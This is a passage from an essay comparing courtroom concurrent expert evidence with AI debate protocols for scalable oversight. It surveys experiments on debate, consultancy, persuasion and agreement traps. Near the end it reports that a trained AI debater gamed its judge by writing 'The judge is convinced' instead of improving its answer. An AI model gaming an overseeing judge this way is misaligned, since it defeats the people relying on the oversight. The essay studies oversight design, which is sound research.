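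The two procedures also treat a change of mind differently. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater can accept an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, but it cannot adopt its opponent's answer and still win. In a hot tub, adopting the other expert's answer can be the most useful thing an expert does. But the AI rules protect better against false agreement, because a debater gains nothing from deferring to a senior colleague or keeping a dispute within the profession.

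A mistake that both sides make is harder to catch. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it, much as a court usually does with a point agreed in a joint statement. A debater that noticed the mistake would have a reason to expose it if this helped it win. But two copies of one system probably have the same blind spots, while two valuers from different firms may not. Equal skill prevents one side from dominating, but it also means that neither is likely to notice what the other has missed.

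In both procedures, the judge hears more than one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments have been less accurate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. But the judge in an AI debate has a much narrower job. That judge decides the debate on the last point the debaters reached, and the rules don't allow the judge to ask questions. A court valuing a building must decide both the cash flow and the rate, and the judge can ask about something neither expert mentioned.

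Training by AI debate also involves many debates, so it can tolerate some wrong decisions, provided that true answers win often enough for the system to learn from them. A court has to decide the case in front of it. If a flaw goes unnoticed in the warehouse owner's trial, the owner gains nothing when later trials expose the same kind of flaw.

### An expert who suspects an error but cannot find it

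Suppose the owner's hydrologist has a computer model with 200 inputs, and it shows that the water came from the river. The insurer's hydrologist has made a rough calculation that convinces him the river could not have supplied that much water. He is sure the model contains a mistake but has not found it.

In a hot tub, he can explain his rough calculation to the judge, and she has to respond to it. This helps if the calculation is simple enough for the judge to follow. But she will probably ask him which input to her model is wrong. If he can't say, the judge has to choose between her detailed model and his general objection, and may well choose the model.

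If an expert believes in her model, questioning an earlier copy of her would not help, because the copy would give the same answers. A hot tub and cross-examination between AI debaters therefore share a weakness in this case, since both need somebody who knows where to look for the flaw.

The newer AI protocols start instead from how many inputs would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If at least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong and the conclusion is false, the insurer's hydrologist could check ten inputs at random and have about a 94% chance of finding at least one error. If one wrong input would be enough, he could point this out without knowing whether that input is wrong.

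A judge could ask the same question in a hot tub, preferably before the session so that the experts have time to test the model. The answers would show which inputs deserve the most attention. But a court could not adopt Li and colleagues' rule that an argument loses if it is too sensitive, because the owner's claim might depend on a single fact, such as whether the drain was blocked. The court would then have to investigate that fact.

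None of this helps much if the expert's doubt comes from experience. When Valuer B feels that A's rate is too low for the building, she has no list of inputs to sample. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise argues that an AI system's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from facts it has learned, and that theories of debate should start from that possibility. In court, the judge could at least ask B how close her past valuations came to the buildings' later sale prices.

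## What experiments with AI debate add

Researchers testing AI debate can use questions whose answers they already know, then count how often the judge is right. Studies of real trials can't do this, because the court's decision is usually the only answer available.

Most of these experiments test whether a second adviser helps by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Courts already hear an expert from each side under sequential evidence, so if debate beats consultancy, that supports having an opposing expert but not necessarily questioning both together. Two advisers who make their cases separately would be a closer match for sequential evidence, but few of the experiments include them.

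### One adviser or two

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test with human judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological subjects, with one true statement in each pair. For example, a judge might decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concerned only exploratory research. The judges, members of the public without expertise in the subject, each chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Judges in the consultancy group questioned a single copy instead.

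Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group started with fewer than half its answers right, so its score would probably have risen somewhat even if judges who had guessed just guessed again. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which gives the nine-point gap between their final scores a rough 95% confidence interval of −6 to 24 points. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Consultancy increased judges' confidence even though their accuracy did not improve.

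Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Human judges became 6.9 percentage points more accurate after a debate, reaching 70.1%, and 1.3 points less accurate after consultancy. Many people already had strong opinions about COVID-19, so debate can apparently correct beliefs as well as fill gaps in knowledge.

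AI judges have benefited less consistently. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines more closely when an opponent helps. A strong AI model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the first model defended its answer alone. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why, and neither model had to defend an assigned position.

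In three of the five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two combinations, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. But it makes sense that in court, too, an opposing expert can help a judge find a mistake only by knowing more than the judge and giving the judge something to check.

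### A missing text or missing expertise

The early experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges who had not read the whole passage one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by people who knew the passage. The arguments did not help the judges. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

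*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) then found that debate clearly beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many mistakes in the human consultancies occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can point the judge to that evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between AI models could also help weaker AI judges and human judges who could not see the text.

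A judge hearing concurrent evidence has usually seen the experts' reports but lacks the training to assess them. The Michael and Khan experiments are therefore most relevant when the judge is missing a fact, such as whether the insurer's hydrologist ever inspected the drain, and less relevant when both experts have the same data and disagree about what it means.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the second situation with AI judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues' results help explain why, since a critic who understands the problem no better than the judge has little to add. Carro and colleagues used human judges, also without a hidden text, and their results suggest that debate can sometimes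 make up for such judges' missing expertise.

### Whether asking questions helps

These experiments provide almost no evidence on cross-examination between AI debaters. Parrish and colleagues used written arguments, and the debaters in the later studies made speeches. A debater could put a question in a speech, but the opponent did not have to answer it. No one questioned a saved copy of an opponent. More recent work on cross-examination is mathematical. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a model in which the cross-examiner either accepts a claim, so the calculation continues, or calls it inaccurate, which ends the debate. The cross-examiner can formally object in this way but does not ask questions as a lawyer would.

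Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges also asked questions, but did not become more accurate. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found that questions from an AI judge between speeches made no significant difference, which they report agrees with Khan and colleagues' findings.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of people questioning one AI adviser. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question GPT-3.5 freely. It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

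The instructions suggested ways for participants to catch a mistake, such as presenting each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and resetting the conversation in between, so that GPT-3.5 could not adjust its second reply to fit its first. This technique is the closest these experiments come to questioning a saved copy.

GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, one for each participant, and people still answered 72 of them correctly. In 40 of those 72 cases, they had drawn out a contradiction, combined what they learned from several questions, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 had simply supported the right answer during the conversation. Questioning therefore helped people overcome 40 of the 192 wrong answers, or about one in five.

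But participants were right only 71% of the time overall, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every original answer. Together, these figures imply that they also ended up wrong about 100 times when the original answer was right. A judge who watches an expert struggle under questioning faces the same risk of rejecting a sound opinion. GPT-3.5 was also an early and fairly weak model, and a more capable one might contradict itself less often.

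Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. Reading the other side made them less deferential, even though the two sides never replied to each other.

The main difference between hot-tubbing and sequential evidence is that experts can reply to each other immediately, and the evidence from AI debate on whether replies help is mixed. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change. One independent critique provided most of the benefit.

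In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters by rewarding them according to an AI judge's verdict. When the first debater could reply to a critic, a deliberately weakened judge did nearly as well as the standard judge did without the reply. The reply did not help the standard judge. An immediate reply may therefore be most useful to a judge who finds the subject difficult, but both experiments used AI judges.

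### Advisers who can change their minds

AI debaters normally have to keep defending the same answer, while experts in a hot tub may concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* best tests this difference. In its experiment, weaker AI models judged 620 advanced questions on which two AI advisers had independently given different answers, only one of which was right. It also had two advisers write separately, so it comes closest to comparing sequential evidence with a joint session.

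| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advice | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| A debate in which neither could change sides | 49.2% |
| A discussion in which either could change sides | 62.1% |

The fixed debate did about as well as guessing between the two answers, and worse than the separate arguments. The discussion did best on average, although a judge who always followed the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%. On the hardest questions, with one pair of advisers, separate arguments scored about 57% and the discussion about 38%. The discussion also lost its advantage over debate when the judge was a stronger model, perhaps because a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict between the advisers.

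The results also illustrate the danger of a joint statement. The advisers nearly always reached agreement, and in the 607 cases the researchers counted, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times. Yet on over a third of the questions, the advisers agreed on the wrong answer although one of them had started with the right one. The researchers call this an "agreement trap". Narrowing the dispute made the mistake harder to notice, and the two valuers might reach false agreement in the same way.

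Pressure to agree can make this worse. Carro and colleagues also put AI judges in panels of three to discuss a debate. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 25% when they could keep disagreeing. The requirement also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 44%.

In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often (27.8% against 11.1%). The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the change. Court rules tell experts to try to agree but let them continue to disagree, and these results are a good reason to keep that freedom.

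### When the better talker is wrong

Critics of hot-tubbing fear that a confident or senior expert will dominate the session. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about what makes a speaker persuasive. They measured people's opinions on British policy before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. In one comparison, the AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did.

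The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up.

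These were private conversations about policy, with nobody there to contradict the persuader. A persuader's skill may have a different effect when someone argues back. Michael and colleagues found that with more skilled debaters, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues found judges agreed more often with a stronger single adviser and made more mistakes as a result.

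That reassurance depends on the two sides having similar skill. A hydrologist who makes ten claims in two minutes may leave her opponent time to answer only three, and a judge may treat the other seven as unchallenged. Giving both experts equal time with a chess clock would not solve this problem. It should help more to take one narrow question at a time and ask for a reply before the next claim. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either measure.

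### Applying the results to a hot tub

The finding that most plausibly carries over to court is that an opponent is valuable when they can identify something the judge can check. This supports hearing more than one expert, as Downes wanted, but courts can also do that by hearing experts one after another. The evidence for hearing them together is weaker, since separate arguments sometimes did better than an exchange.

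Human judges in the experiments decided a single question online, usually after reading a few short speeches. A trial judge may have days of evidence and has to explain the decision. The experiments don't show whether that extra time would make an exchange between experts more useful or let the judge work out the disagreement from separate reports without one.

The questions researchers choose also leave out some of a court's hardest cases. In a typical test, one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. In court, both valuers may have forgotten the repairs, or the best value may lie between their figures. If researchers guarantee that one side is right, they cannot find out whether a joint session exposes a mistake that both sides share.

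An AI debater may also be assigned an answer it would otherwise reject, whereas lawyers often choose experts whose existing views favour the client. Such an expert may be more willing than an assigned debater to concede a specific error, but less able to see an error in a familiar method. Elasky and colleagues' format is closer to court practice in this respect because the critic can agree, although nobody pays the critic to favour a side.

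### What designers of AI debate can take from courts

Courts have learned to be careful with points that experts agree on, and the Australian guidelines let lawyers question experts about matters outside the agenda. An AI protocol could similarly assign another system to challenge any answer the advisers agree on. That system would need to differ from the advisers, or it might make the same mistake.

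Using different AI systems as advisers could create an imbalance like the one courts look for in experts' seniority and qualifications. In the disagreement-resolution experiment, GPT-4o adopted the other adviser's answer in 86% of its moves, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 46%. The researchers concluded that Claude therefore largely determined how well the pair did. Designers would need to record which adviser changed its answer, as well as whether the two agreed, to tell whether a good argument persuaded it or it simply deferred.

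Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at once because earlier research had found that judges could favour the second speaker. In concurrent evidence, the judge can alternate which expert answers first, but a protocol that depends on one debater replying to the other needs a similar safeguard.

Guidance for English judges also recommends ordinary cross-examination for serious challenges to an expert's honesty or competence. The disagreement-resolution experiment assumed that its advisers would generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and the paper acknowledges that dishonest advisers would undermine it. Designers who cannot make that assumption need to test the adviser separately, for example with questions whose answers are known, before relying on its cooperation.

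Finally, people adapt to a procedure once it affects who wins, as Davies and Edmond expected lawyers to do when choosing experts for a hot tub. AI training can produce similar adaptation much faster. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a debater without an opponent learned to write statements such as "The judge is convinced" instead of improving its answer. Carro, Elasky and their colleagues tested models that had not been trained under their debate rules. A protocol that works with such models may stop working once training rewards them for exploiting it, so designers need to test it again after training.
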